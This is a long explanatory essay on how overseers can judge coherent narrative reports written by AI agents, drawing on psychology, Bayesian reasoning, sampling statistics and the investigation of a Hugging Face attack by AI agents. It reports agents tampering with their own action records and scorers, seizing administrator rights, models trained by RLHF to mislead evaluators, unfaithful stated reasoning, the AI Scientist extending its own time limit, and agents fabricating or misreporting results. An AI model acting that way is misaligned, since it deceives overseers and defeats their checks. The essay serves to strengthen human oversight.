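Professional forecasters also rated a more detailed story as more likely. Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them working analysts. One group put the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983 at 0.14 percent. Another group put the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a suspension of relations at 0.47 percent, although the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone. Neither group saw the other's question. An overseer is in the same position, because she reads one version of the story and has no plainer one to compare it with.

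Causes and motives are especially persuasive. Students read about a Mr. P., a businessman with a smuggling conviction who was under police investigation, and ranked how likely the police were to reach various conclusions. 23 percent ranked his having killed an employee above his being a drug addict, but 50 percent did when the option said he had killed the employee to stop him talking to the police. In another problem, 58 percent of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. The figure fell to 29 percent when the age and the heart attack belonged to two unrelated men, so that the age no longer helped to explain the heart attack.

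Critics object that some people take "probable" to mean roughly "plausible", and that errors become much rarer when the question asks how many people out of a hundred fit each description. Tversky and Kahneman partly answered this objection by asking people to bet on sequences of rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Most preferred green-red-green-red-red-red to the same sequence without its first green, though the longer sequence can't come up unless the shorter one does. The wording therefore probably explains only some of the errors. Even those errors matter for oversight, because an overseer who takes "likely" to mean "makes a good story" will also accept too many good stories.

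Tversky and Kahneman give the example of a lawyer who fills in a guess about a motive. The guess makes the case more coherent but can only lower its probability. An agent's report may contain similar guesses. It may describe customers' repeated attempts in the same words whether the agent found them in the logs or assumed them because they would explain the long queue. If the agent found them, the log entries are evidence and may make the rest of the account more probable. If it assumed them, they are one more claim that could be false.

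### What jurors do with evidence

Jurors have to make sense of a large amount of evidence that arrives out of order and with many gaps. The psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie proposed that jurors do this by building a story, which they then match to a verdict. On this "story model", jurors base their decision on the story rather than the evidence.

In *Explanation-Based Decision Making* (1987), Pennington and Hastie tested whether a side wins more verdicts when its story is easier to follow. They played 130 students a recorded summary of a real murder trial, with fifty sentences of evidence for each side. Students heard each side's evidence either in the order the events had happened (story order) or in the order it had come out in court (witness order). The percentages voting guilty were as follows.

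| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All the students heard the same hundred sentences, so the gap between 31 and 78 percent comes from the order of the sentences. The students also rated evidence as stronger when it was in story order, and their rating of one side depended on how the other side had presented its case. They listened to a tape and didn't deliberate with a jury, so the effect may be smaller in a courtroom. Still, the experiment is good evidence that order alone can change a decision. An AI-written narrative is much like the arrangement that produced the most convictions, because it puts its own explanation in story order and leaves the evidence for any rival explanation scattered through the logs.

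A story also affects what people remember. In an earlier experiment by Pennington and Hastie, people who had reached a verdict tended to "recognise" sentences that fitted their story but that nobody had shown them. In a 1999 study by Keith Holyoak and Dan Simon, which used an invented libel case, people's opinions of unrelated arguments in the case shifted to support a verdict as they moved towards it. An overseer may therefore feel that all the evidence supports an account partly because she has already accepted it.

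In *The O.J. Simpson Stories* (1996), Hastie and Pennington say that jurors are more confident in a story when it accounts for more of the evidence (coverage), when it is consistent, plausible and complete (coherence), and when there is no other coherent story (uniqueness). Jurors have heard the evidence that a lawyer's story leaves out, but someone who reads only an agent's report has seen just the evidence that the report uses. The report's story therefore seems to account for all the evidence, and it seems unique unless the agent mentions an alternative.

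Jurors tend to give too little weight to how credible the sources are and how strong each inference is, according to Hastie and Pennington's *Implications of the Story Model for the Trial Judge's Behavior*. Judges seemed to spend more time on both. That observation comes from only four judges and two cases, but it suggests that training can direct people's attention to the sources and inferences behind a story.

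### When agreement is evidence

Bayesian epistemology, the branch of philosophy that uses probability to study how evidence should change belief, explains more exactly when coherence is evidence of truth. *Bayesian Epistemology* (Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, 2003) and *Against Coherence* (Erik Olsson, 2005) treat the parts of a story as reports from sources that may be unreliable. Agreement between reports makes the claim they share more probable if two conditions hold. Each source must be at least partly reliable, meaning that it is more likely to make the report if the claim is true than if it is false. The sources must also be independent, meaning that they don't copy each other or share the same mistakes.

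Suppose the engineer gives the configuration change a 10 percent chance of being the cause before she sees any evidence. That is odds of 1 to 9. She then gets two reports blaming the change, each four times likelier if the change was to blame than if it wasn't. Each independent report multiplies the odds by four:

1/9 × 4 × 4 = 16/9

Odds of 16 to 9 equal a probability of 64 percent. If the second report merely repeats the first, she can multiply by four only once, which gives odds of 4 to 9, or 31 percent. For the partly copied report in the table below, each source blames the change 80 percent of the time if the change was the cause and 20 percent of the time if it wasn't.

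| Reports blaming the change | Probability that it was the cause |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| One | 31% |
| Two, independent | 64% |
| Two, but the second has an even chance of being a copy | 40% |
| Two, but the second is certainly a copy | 31% |
| Two, independent but no better than chance | 10% |

If there is an even chance that the second report was copied from the first, it adds less than half of what it would have added if it were independent. Reports from sources that are no better than chance add nothing, however many agree.

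Both books also prove that no general measure of coherence can guarantee that a story is true, or even that the more coherent of two stories is more probable. This holds even when the sources are independent and partly reliable. Bovens and Hartmann show that which of two stories is more probable can change as the sources become more reliable, even though the parts of each story fit together exactly as before. They can rank some pairs of stories by coherence, but not all. An overseer therefore can't decide how far to trust an account from its coherence score alone.

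The engineer's report contains four statements that support blaming the change: the change came before the failure, the connections ran out, the payment service timed out, and undoing the change ended the trouble. If these were four independent reports, each as strong as those above, they would raise her estimate that the change was to blame from 10 percent to 97 percent. But if the agent settled on the change after the first statement and interpreted everything else to fit, she has little more than one report, and her estimate should rise only to about 31 percent.

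The database and the payment service keep separate logs that may well be independent, but one model chose the log lines and wrote every sentence about them, so those sentences are not independent of each other. Agreement from a second AI checker may add little if the checker tends to make the same mistakes as the first model.

### Five ways a story takes in an error

Errors that contradict the rest of a story are easy to see, so the ones that survive are those that fit it. They often leave a sign in the text.

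| How the error gets in | What the reader can see |
|---|---|
| The data were selected | Every item cited supports the conclusion, and nothing is said about how the agent searched or what it dropped |
| Anomalies were explained away | Each odd reading has its own innocent explanation |
| A link was invented | "This led to" or "because", with no record cited for the link itself |
| A scattered process became one actor | A single subject that "decided" or "wanted", with few numbers |
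| The writer took the viewpoint of the party under review | That party's own terms and excuses, in the writer's voice |

**Selected data** can mislead even if the analysis is faultless. OpenAI first gave the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack transcripts it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web domain. An account based on them would tend to suggest that the agents were working only on the break-in. Wijk and colleagues later estimated that even on the busiest afternoon of the attack, about 40 percent of the message board traffic was unrelated to it.

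The operators at Three Mile Island missed the open valve because they **explained away anomalies**. In a written account, the sign of this is a series of small, unrelated excuses. An account is often more trustworthy when its writer admits that something remains unexplained. Wijk and colleagues report that a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and add, "We don't know why." In a tidier report, they might have written that the agents' budgets had run out.

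**Invented links** often join an intention to an action. In one case Wijk and colleagues describe, an attacking agent's reasoning suggested that it would take down its own target program as an experiment. In its write-up, the analysis agent did not make clear whether it had confirmed that this happened, and the investigators pointed out the gap. A less careful writer would have reported the plan as something the agent had done. Attacking agents also invented links. One used the timing of two large waves of resets to predict a third and persuaded other agents to hurry their plans, but no wave came when it expected one.

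A long record is much easier to tell as the story of a single actor. *The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) describes how press reports turned about 1,200 agents into a "swarm", a "hive mind" and a "hierarchical quasi-government". The reports recast temporary coordinators as leaders and experiments that involved losses as sacrifices. For example, Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) has headings in which the agents "built an organization" and "sacrificed their own", and it describes a "new boss" who assigns jobs across the swarm.

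That boss was real, but it had a smaller role than "boss" suggests. Wijk and colleagues estimate that it sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. Nine of thirty randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it, and it was not the main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face. The founding scene is also doubtful, because the first message on the main board was a request for help, and agents had already been using another board for about five hours. Grinbaum's title comes from an ancient Jewish text in which two hundred angels swear an oath on Mount Hermon. He found no such oath in the published record of the agents, whose customs grew out of many small exchanges.

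Grinbaum does not think such stories are simply mistakes, because people may need a protagonist to understand an event of this size at all. He worries that once readers blame the collective, they look less closely at the people who designed and supervised the agents. This is a reasonable reading of the coverage, though he did not measure what readers concluded. He also calls the collective "the Board" and argues that it had real authority over its members. His evidence for that authority comes from exchanges that AI helped select, and he acknowledges that nobody knows how typical they are.

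An outage report can contain the same mistake on a smaller scale. "The payment service overwhelmed the database" gives one cause, but the load may have come from thousands of customers and several programs, each retrying for its own reason. An engineer who believes the sentence will repair only the payment service.

A summary can adopt **the viewpoint of the party under review** by repeating a single word. The attackers, whose side GPT-5.6 Sol often took, called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen the answer to its task by a forbidden route, because they thought the scorer would then disqualify it. A summary that uses the word without quotation marks makes evidence of cheating sound like an accident that happened to the agent. An outage report can adopt a supplier's viewpoint in the same way if it repeats the supplier's phrase "customer-side misconfiguration".

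Accurate accounts can show any of these signs. Some odd readings do have separate innocent causes, and sometimes one person really was in charge. The signs are most useful for deciding which sentences to check first.

### Length, fluency and confidence

Readers can't easily separate the quality of an explanation from the quality of its prose. In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the model's accuracy. Longer explanations made them more confident, even though the answers were no more accurate. Participants' estimates improved when the researchers reworded the explanations to match the model's internal confidence.

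In a 2024 study, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions to answer, some with the help of an AI search engine. People agreed with the system less and answered more accurately when it began its answers with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". An impersonal phrase, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect.

Hallsworth argues in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that a model's fluent caveats also reassure the human supervisor, because they make the model seem to have an inner supervisor that will speak up if something is wrong. He offers no experiment, and Kim's results point the other way, but both effects could be real. A caveat helps if it appears where the model is more likely to be wrong. If every paragraph is hedged equally, the report looks careful but the reader can't tell where to check.

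### Training on human approval

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and developers train the first model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. If people sometimes approve wrong answers because they are long or assertive, RLHF may teach the model to write such answers.

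In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train small models to answer questions about long passages or to write programs. Human evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to test a program. After the training, evaluators approved the models' output more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the output was correct about as often as before. Evaluators also accepted more of the wrong answers.

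| Task | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, with ratings specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, with general preference ratings | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The wrong answers had become more coherent. Before training, a model might start by defending answer A and end by defending B, and evaluators noticed the inconsistency. After training, it argued consistently for the wrong choice, sometimes citing made-up statistics. The faulty programs became harder to read and more often passed the few simple tests that evaluators wrote for them.

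*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) reports serious faults in the original set-up. The model that predicted the ratings was not given the passages, so it could score an argument only on whether it sounded right. The model being trained was given passages cut so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions were unanswerable. When Chandna and colleagues fixed these faults and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They repeated only one of the three experiments, and did not repeat the part with human evaluators.

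Their criticism is convincing, and the original figures are a poor guide to ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues still accept that training on approval can encourage models to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating above 80 percent. On one of its benchmarks, RLHF also increased empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and "paltering", which means using true statements to mislead.

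In the 2024 experiment, the rating model at first judged arguments without seeing the passage, and training on its ratings produced persuasive wrong answers. Once it could see the passage, training produced right answers. An engineer who rates incident reports without opening the logs is like the rating model that couldn't see the passage. If her team keeps the prompts and agents whose reports get the best ratings, it will select for persuasive reports, even if nobody retrains a model. Wen and colleagues also found that models trained directly on correctness misled people far less often when they were wrong. This kind of training is possible for programs that can be tested, but it is harder to apply to explanations of outages because the team seldom learns the right answer.

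### Whether stated reasoning matches its causes

An overseer who doubts a conclusion can ask the agent how it reached it. The answer will usually be clear and sensible, but it may not describe what produced the conclusion. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models example questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong. In their explanations, the models argued for A on its merits and almost never mentioned the pattern.

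Newer models that reason at length before they answer did somewhat better. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions and looked at cases where a model had evidently used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in about 25 percent of those cases and DeepSeek R1 in about 39 percent. These models are now old, and the hints were simple enough to use without writing anything down. That same year, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models have much more trouble hiding their reasoning when a task is so hard that they need to work through it in writing.

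The Hugging Face transcripts fit that finding. At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and one reasoned openly about a "sanitized fake trajectory". Wijk and colleagues saw no such interest in disguising the agents' written reasoning. They suspect this is partly because OpenAI tries not to train its models on that reasoning, so the agents had little cause to expect a scorer to read it. For this incident, the agents' reasoning may therefore be a better source than parts of their action logs. It is still weak evidence about their exact motives. Grinbaum sensibly treats it as a record of the reasons the agents gave, which may differ from what caused their actions.

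An explanation written after the event deserves less trust than reasoning written during the work. If the engineer asks the agent why it ruled out a burst of traffic, it may reply that visitor numbers were normal, even if it never looked at them before she asked. She can check whether the numbers were normal, which matters more for the outage than whether the agent relied on them. The agent's record of the files it opened would show whether it had looked at the numbers before she asked.

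### Coherence as a filter

Checking an account for coherence is still useful. Two statements that contradict each other can't both be true, so an incoherent account contains at least one error. Contradictions are also easy to look for, since the engineer needs only the account itself. The evaluators in Wen's experiment caught many of the untrained model's mistakes this way.

How much a reader learns from finding no contradiction in an account depends on how often wrong accounts are coherent. Suppose 80 percent of an agent's accounts are right, and 90 percent of the right ones are coherent. If only half of the wrong ones are coherent, a coherent account has an 88 percent chance of being right. If 90 percent of the wrong ones are coherent, the chance is 80 percent, the same as before she read it. As models get better at writing, she learns less from a coherent account, but a contradiction is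 still as good a reason to investigate.

Added details make a story less probable, but they also give a reader more to test. Hastie and Pennington note that the prosecution in the Simpson trial committed itself early to a detailed story of the police investigation, and the defence then found many small inconsistencies in it. An account that puts the configuration change at 02:04 on a named server is easier to refute than one that blames "a recent change". If the specific account survives a serious attempt to refute it, the engineer has good reason to trust it more.

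A story's coherence is much better evidence that it is true when the facts came before the story. Captain B.'s final explanation of the helicopter collision was convincing because it accounted for facts that he already had and had not chosen to suit it. When an agent has picked the facts, the engineer can get some of the same benefit by bringing one of her own, such as a log line from her random sample or the timeouts at 02:02, and checking whether the agent's account can explain it without adding an assumption just to make it fit.

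## Checking the evidence behind the story

The engineer can test much of her outage report without repeating the agent's analysis. She can check what the agent searched, what it left out, whether the logs are sound, and whether they support the most important claims. That order makes sense because confirming that the agent reported a log line accurately is of little use if it never opened the logs of half the servers.

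### What the agent searched

She should begin with a list of the files the agent opened, the time range it read in each, the terms it searched for, and anything it tried to open and couldn't. The software that runs an agent can usually record all this, and that record is a better source than the agent's own description of its search.

Some search rules determine the conclusion in advance. An agent that searches only for "connection" and "configuration" will find a story about connections and configuration. The first roughly 285 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues received had this problem, because OpenAI had picked them for signs of the intrusion.

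For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler rule: take every transcript from that week's test runs that contained the message board's address followed by "zz", the letters that began the agents' messages. This returned 1,196 transcripts. The new rule was better because it selected agents by where they had been, regardless of what they did there. It is also short enough to state in one sentence, so an outsider can judge it.

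Searches that found nothing belong on the engineer's list too. "No errors on the database server" may mean that the server was healthy or that the agent looked in the wrong folder.

### What the agent left out

To measure coverage, she can draw items at random from the raw record and check whether the agent had access to each one. The items have to come from a record that the agent did not select. For example, she could take a hundred failed orders from the payment company's list and, without needing to know why any of them failed, look for each in the logs the agent read. If thirty are missing, the agent probably lacked some server's logs.

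The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could compare two records of the same events, the transcripts and the message board. On their second visit, they drew 100 board messages at random, excluding files, and had an analysis agent search the transcripts for each message's author. Fifteen of the messages were about the attack, and the agent found the author for only three of them. OpenAI later searched more carefully and found the author for six of the fifteen.

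OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, narrowed to about 300 that were very clearly about the attack. It traced 25 percent of those 300. The search probably missed a few authors, so OpenAI estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30 percent of the activity. When the investigators had the fuller set of transcripts, they drew another 100 messages on any subject. Their analysis agent found the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for six more.

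The table adds a 95 percent confidence interval to each result, calculated with the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) method. Intervals calculated this way contain the true share in at least 95 percent of samples.

| Transcripts | What the searchers found | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early set | Authors of 3 of 15 attack messages | 20% | 4–48% |
| Early set, closer search | Authors of 6 of the same 15 | 40% | 16–68% |
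| Early set, OpenAI's larger sample | Authors of about 75 of 300 attack messages | 25% | 20–30% |
| Final set | Likely authors of 99 of 100 messages | 99% | 95–100% |
| Final set | Exact actions behind 93 of the 100 | 93% | 86–97% |

Three out of fifteen was just enough to suggest that the transcripts covered less than half of the attack. That justified warning readers and requesting more data, but not estimating how much was missing. After the closer search, it was no longer safe to conclude even that the transcripts covered less than half.

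The jump from three to six also reveals search error, which the intervals don't account for. When a searcher can't find a message's author, the transcript may be missing or the searcher may have overlooked it. A larger sample reduces sampling error but doesn't correct for poor searching. In the final test, the investigators told their agent to search exhaustively and to try other methods when a search failed.

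OpenAI's 300 messages made it clear that, even with some authors missed, the early transcripts covered only a minority of the attack, although OpenAI had chosen them because they showed signs of it.

For the final set, Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for "well over 95%" of the board's activity. This is probably true, but it slightly exceeds what the sample alone can support, since the sample's interval starts just below 95 percent. They think they have a bit over 90 percent of the actions. The rest are missing because some transcripts break off early and others lost a stretch when a system reset returned the agent to an earlier state. A separate calculation put the loss from resets at 3 or 4 percent, which is consistent with their estimate.

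Their breakdown of the final 100 messages adds up to 101. If the true count of traced messages was 98, the interval would start at 93 percent instead of 95, so the error hardly matters. But a reader can catch this sort of error by adding up a column, without access to the transcripts.

The transcripts could pass the test and still lack many quiet agents, because an agent that wrote a thousand messages is a thousand times as likely to turn up in the sample as one that wrote a single message. The messages also all came from one board, and some agents passed files to one another through outside services. Wijk and colleagues scanned the transcripts for such channels and think these carried a small minority of the traffic. The engineer's failed orders similarly leave out customers whose browsers never reached the shop.

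She can use the same method on the data a filter removed. The full copy of the board's storage area held about 20 million entries, and the investigators limited their main analysis to the 1.2 million that began with "zz". With help from an OpenAI researcher, they also examined the other 18.8 million and found nothing that looked like deliberate messages. Most of those entries seemed to be left over from agents' attempts to reach web addresses or move data.

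*Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes building such filters by repeatedly designing, validating and revising a scanner. Each round should include checking some of the items the scanner rejected. The investigators could find false alarms by reading the hits from their sweep about alerting humans, but they couldn't find the real cases the sweep had missed.

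### Whether the record is sound

Covering the logs well helps little if they are false, so the engineer should ask who could have changed them and when someone copied them. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, but agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it by 19 July. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages and fail, and they think the agents had little reason to keep trying. They think it unlikely that anyone altered the copy in a way that matters, but they don't rule it out. That seems right, and only a second copy that the agents could not reach would have let them be more certain.

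Most errors in ordinary logs are accidental. If two servers' clocks differ by three minutes, the timeouts logged at 02:02 may have come after the configuration change logged at 02:04. The engineer can check by comparing the two timestamps for an event that both servers recorded, such as a request one sent to the other.

The investigators did something similar with their reconstructed times. They asked OpenAI for the true times of twenty actions, ten that they had read directly from the transcripts and ten that they had estimated. The direct readings were right to within seconds and the estimates to within a few minutes. This small check was useful because their own, much larger test mostly covered stretches where known times were close together. An error of a few minutes made little difference to their account, which covered days, but it would ruin the engineer's, which depends on a two-minute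 gap.

### How many claims to check

Once she trusts the record, she can compare the agent's claims with it. Suppose the full report behind her one-page summary makes several hundred claims, and she checks *n* of them at random. If a share *p* of the claims is wrong, her chance of finding at least one error is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula she used for random log lines. With thirty checks and 5 percent of claims wrong, the chance is 1 − 0.95<sup>30</sup>, or 79 percent.

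If she checks *n* claims and finds no errors, she can work out how high the report's error rate *p* could still be. She sets the probability of finding no errors, (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, equal to 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *n* is fairly large. Thirty clean checks are therefore compatible with errors in nearly 10 percent of the claims.

| Random checks | Chance of finding an error if 5% are wrong | If 1% are wrong | Highest plausible error rate if she finds none |
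|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 10% | 26% |
| 30 | 79% | 26% | 10% |
| 60 | 95% | 45% | 5% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% | 3% |

These figures describe the report as a whole, but she needs to know whether its conclusion is right. A shorter report might contain forty claims, one of them wrong. The agent writes that the change at 02:04 cut the number of database connections, when that change altered a different setting. This error makes the report's explanation of the outage false, even though its error rate is only 2.5 percent. If she checks ten claims at random, she has a 25 percent chance of including the wrong one, rising to 75 percent if she checks thirty.

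She should therefore check the key claims first. She can find them by crossing out each claim in turn and asking whether she would still want the same safety check on configuration changes. If the answer is no for four claims, checking those four carefully will find the error, while checking four at random would have a 10 percent chance of finding it.

It is still worth checking a few random claims afterwards, since she may have misjudged which claims are key. If several minor claims are wrong, she has reason to look harder at the important ones. However many claims she checks, only the coverage test can find an omission, because every claim can be true in a report that ignores the second data centre.

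### Following a claim to its source

Checking a claim means opening the log at the place the agent cites and reading the surrounding lines, because an accurate excerpt can still mislead. For example, if the agent quotes "connection pool exhausted" from 02:06, the line may come from a test server that logs it every night at about two, or the next line may show that connections were available again a second later.

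The Hugging Face investigators had this trouble with more than the name PHASEONE. One of their searches flagged an agent that seemed to have tampered with its transcript before the main message board existed. They now think the flag was wrong. The transcript may have been out of order, the estimated time may have been far off, or the event may not have been tampering. Someone who read only the flagged entry would have missed these possibilities and reported a surprising discovery.

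Context also shows how fine a distinction the evidence can support. The model that sorted messages by topic often confused attempts to alter transcripts with attempts to trick the scorer directly, so Wijk and colleagues merged the two categories in their charts. With separate lines, readers would have drawn conclusions from differences that the model could not reliably detect.

The evidence for an agent's claim should lead back to something the agent did not write. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a person who used a web-browsing agent to order food. The agent wrote in its log that it had added three items to the cart. The person believed the log, but the cart in the browser held only two. Similarly, a footnote in an incident report can lead to the agent's working notes, which show the engineer only that the agent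 wrote the same thing twice.

Even the right log may confirm both the change at 02:04 and the timeouts that followed without showing that the change caused the timeouts. Establishing the cause requires testing that explanation against rival ones.

### What displays of an agent's steps do to reviewers

Software companies often try to make an agent's work easier to check by showing users each step it took. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of such displays at Microsoft Research, each with twelve employees of a large technology company. All three used Magentic-UI, an interface that lists a browsing agent's plan and actions beside screenshots.

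In the first study, people supervised several tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts were wrong. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and made up an estimate. Only three of the six people noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Participants also complained that the list of steps was long and repetitive.

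For the second study, the researchers made three shorter displays by hand. Participants, most of whom had been in the first study, looked at finished tasks and judged whether the answers were right.

| Display | What it showed | Wrong answers caught | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's actions in order | 39% | 7 minutes |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 5 minutes |
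| Specification | What a right answer required, and what the agent had assumed | 65% | 9 minutes |

Each percentage comes from only 23 judgements, and each display came with its own tasks, so the errors in the specification's tasks may have been easier to find. Participants' comments are more informative than the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "it shows supporting evidence for all the criteria that I can think of". A sensible plan can still contain a badly executed step, and the flowchart showed the plan clearly but made such a step easy to overlook.

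The third study compared the original interface with a new one built around the specification. The new interface marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, listed the agent's assumptions, and linked the requirements and assumptions to the relevant steps and screenshots. Twelve new participants used both interfaces, with a soft limit of five minutes per answer. When they caught an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Their overall accuracy was 77 percent with the new interface and 73 percent with the old one.

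The averages in the paper imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, so that small gain came entirely from rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new one. Participants were also more confident in the wrong answers they accepted with the new display, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale against 3.6 with the old one. The study is too small to show how large this effect is. The researchers suspect it was caused by the green check marks, which they had placed wherever the agent treated a requirement as met in its own account, even if it was not.

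These results make the spot-check figures look optimistic, because the formula assumes that a reviewer recognises every error she looks at. If she recognises only half of them, thirty checks of a report with 5 percent of its claims wrong will find an error 53 percent of the time instead of 79. If she finds no errors, the true error rate could still be nearly 20 percent. The engineer may recognise more than half, since she can spend ten minutes on one claim, while Microsoft's participants judged whole answers in about four.

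She should still be careful about what she chooses to check, because participants often confirmed the arithmetic, or that a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. The list of assumptions is the part of the design most worth copying. Several participants praised it, and two used it to find errors. An agent that had to write "I estimated the youth price because I could not find it" would have given the aquarium's visitors a better chance of noticing the error than check marks could.

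### Judging how the analysis was made

People who supervise human analysts face the same problem with finished reports. Zelik, Patterson and Woods (2007), in *When Is Analysis Sufficient?*, asked nine professional intelligence analysts, with a median of twenty years' experience, to act as the supervisor of two fictional junior colleagues. Each colleague's two-page report covered the obstacles to using liquefied natural gas in the United States. The researchers designed one report to reflect careful work and the other shallow work.

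The supervisors first judged only the reports. They then saw how each junior analyst had worked, including the searches, the documents read, the hypotheses considered and the people consulted. The careful analyst had read 26 documents and talked to others six times, while the shallow one had read seven and talked to someone once.

Five of the nine changed their minds about which analysis was more rigorous. Three thought one of the reports was ready for a decision maker before they saw the records, and only one still did afterwards. Zelik and colleagues conclude that seeing the process influences judgements of rigour, even among people who say it won't.

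It is less clear whether this improved those judgements. Three of the five switched to the careful analysis, but the other two switched away from it, so the number who agreed with the researchers' design rose only from six to seven. The only supervisor who still had a report ready to send chose the shallow one. He accepted that the other analyst had worked more rigorously, but did not think this had made the report better.

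The supervisors mostly agreed about which records were useful, ranking the key documents and the hypotheses highest and the analysts' filing systems lowest. But they interpreted the same record in opposite ways, with some taking consultation with colleagues as a sign of diligence and others as a sign that the analyst did not understand the subject. An engineer who receives many process records may therefore change her mind without getting closer to the truth, unless she has decided beforehand what to look for.

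Zelik and colleagues suggest a way to decide. None of the nine asked whether the juniors had followed a standard method, so the researchers changed their definition of rigour from following such a method to producing an analysis that is sufficient for its purpose. They divide rigour into eight attributes. The middle column below draws on their descriptions and, for the last four attributes, on a summary sheet at cyberwar.nl. The questions apply the attributes to the outage.

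| Attribute | What a strong analysis does | What the engineer can ask |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring hypotheses | Looks beyond the first framing for the most probable explanation | Which other causes did the agent consider? |
| Searching for information | Tries to cover all the relevant data | Which servers and hours did it read? |
| Validating information | Cross-checks systematically, using sources close to the events | Does a second log confirm the time of the change? |
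| Examining each source's stance | Studies how a source's background may colour its account | Did any of this come from the database supplier? |
| Testing sensitivity | Considers how the explanation holds up if a source proves wrong | What if the visitor counter was faulty? |
| Consulting specialists | Asks experts | Has the database team read the report? |
| Synthesising | Combines the data and weighs different interpretations | Does the report explain the log lines or only list them? |
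| Criticising the explanation | Has others review the reasoning and marks its weak steps | Which step is the agent least sure of? |

Some evidence links rigorous analysis to accurate forecasts. Manger and van der Weide (2025), in *The Effect of Analytical Rigor on Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts*, rated the rigour of 105 forecasts from a Dutch military course for intelligence analysts, using a scale based on American standards. Forecasts that came true tended to score higher. However, the link between rigour and well-judged probabilities was weak, and the forecasters were trainees. Better analysts may also be more careful and more accurate, without the care causing the accuracy.

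Some signs of rigour also mean less when the analyst is an AI. A person who read twenty-six documents in a few hours had probably worked hard. An agent can open ten thousand files in that time, so a long reading list is no evidence that it weighed any of them. The engineer can learn more from how the agent handled a file that contradicted its explanation.

In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) draw a related distinction from their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Scientists trust a result partly because it comes from a method that their colleagues can examine and dispute. An agent improvises, and its steps may include shortcuts and substitutions that nobody would have approved. Their example is the AI Scientist, a research system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When some of its experiments ran past a time limit, the system tried to edit the code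 to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. A reader of the finished results would have had no reason to suspect this, but could have found the edit in the record of what the system had done.

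## Testing the causal claims against rival explanations

Every fact in a narrative can be correct even when its causal claim is wrong. Three weeks after the checkout failure, orders at the shop start timing out at 14:10 on a Tuesday, and the analysis agent blames a software release. It correctly reports that the release went out at 13:58 and changed the code that saves orders, and that the errors come from that code. But the code would have produced the same errors if a surge of customers had overloaded it, or if a disk in the database server had begun to fail.

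### Evidence that separates the explanations

Evidence is diagnostic when it is much more probable under one explanation than under its rivals. The likelihood ratio puts a number on this. To compare the release with the disk, the engineer estimates how likely a piece of evidence would be if the release had caused the outage, and divides that by how likely it would be if the disk had:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if the release did it) ÷ P(evidence, if the disk did it)

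As before, she multiplies her odds by this ratio, and a ratio of 1 changes nothing.

She bases her starting probabilities on the shop's last twenty outages. Releases caused twelve of them, traffic surges five and failing disks three, so she begins with 60, 25 and 15 percent. The first four rows below come from the agent's report. She found the evidence in the last row herself, on a monitoring page for the database server that the agent had not opened.

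| Evidence | Chance of it if the release did it | If a surge did it | If the disk did it | Probability of the release so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders timed out | 95% | 95% | 95% | 60% |
| Waiting requests piled up | 90% | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| Trouble began within 15 minutes of a release | 80% | 20% | 20% | 86% |
| Requests per minute doubled | 40% | 90% | 40% | 77% |
| Disk writes took ten times as long as usual | 10% | 20% | 90% | 49% |

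The top two items fill most of the agent's report, but they don't help identify the cause, because all three possible causes would make orders time out and requests pile up.

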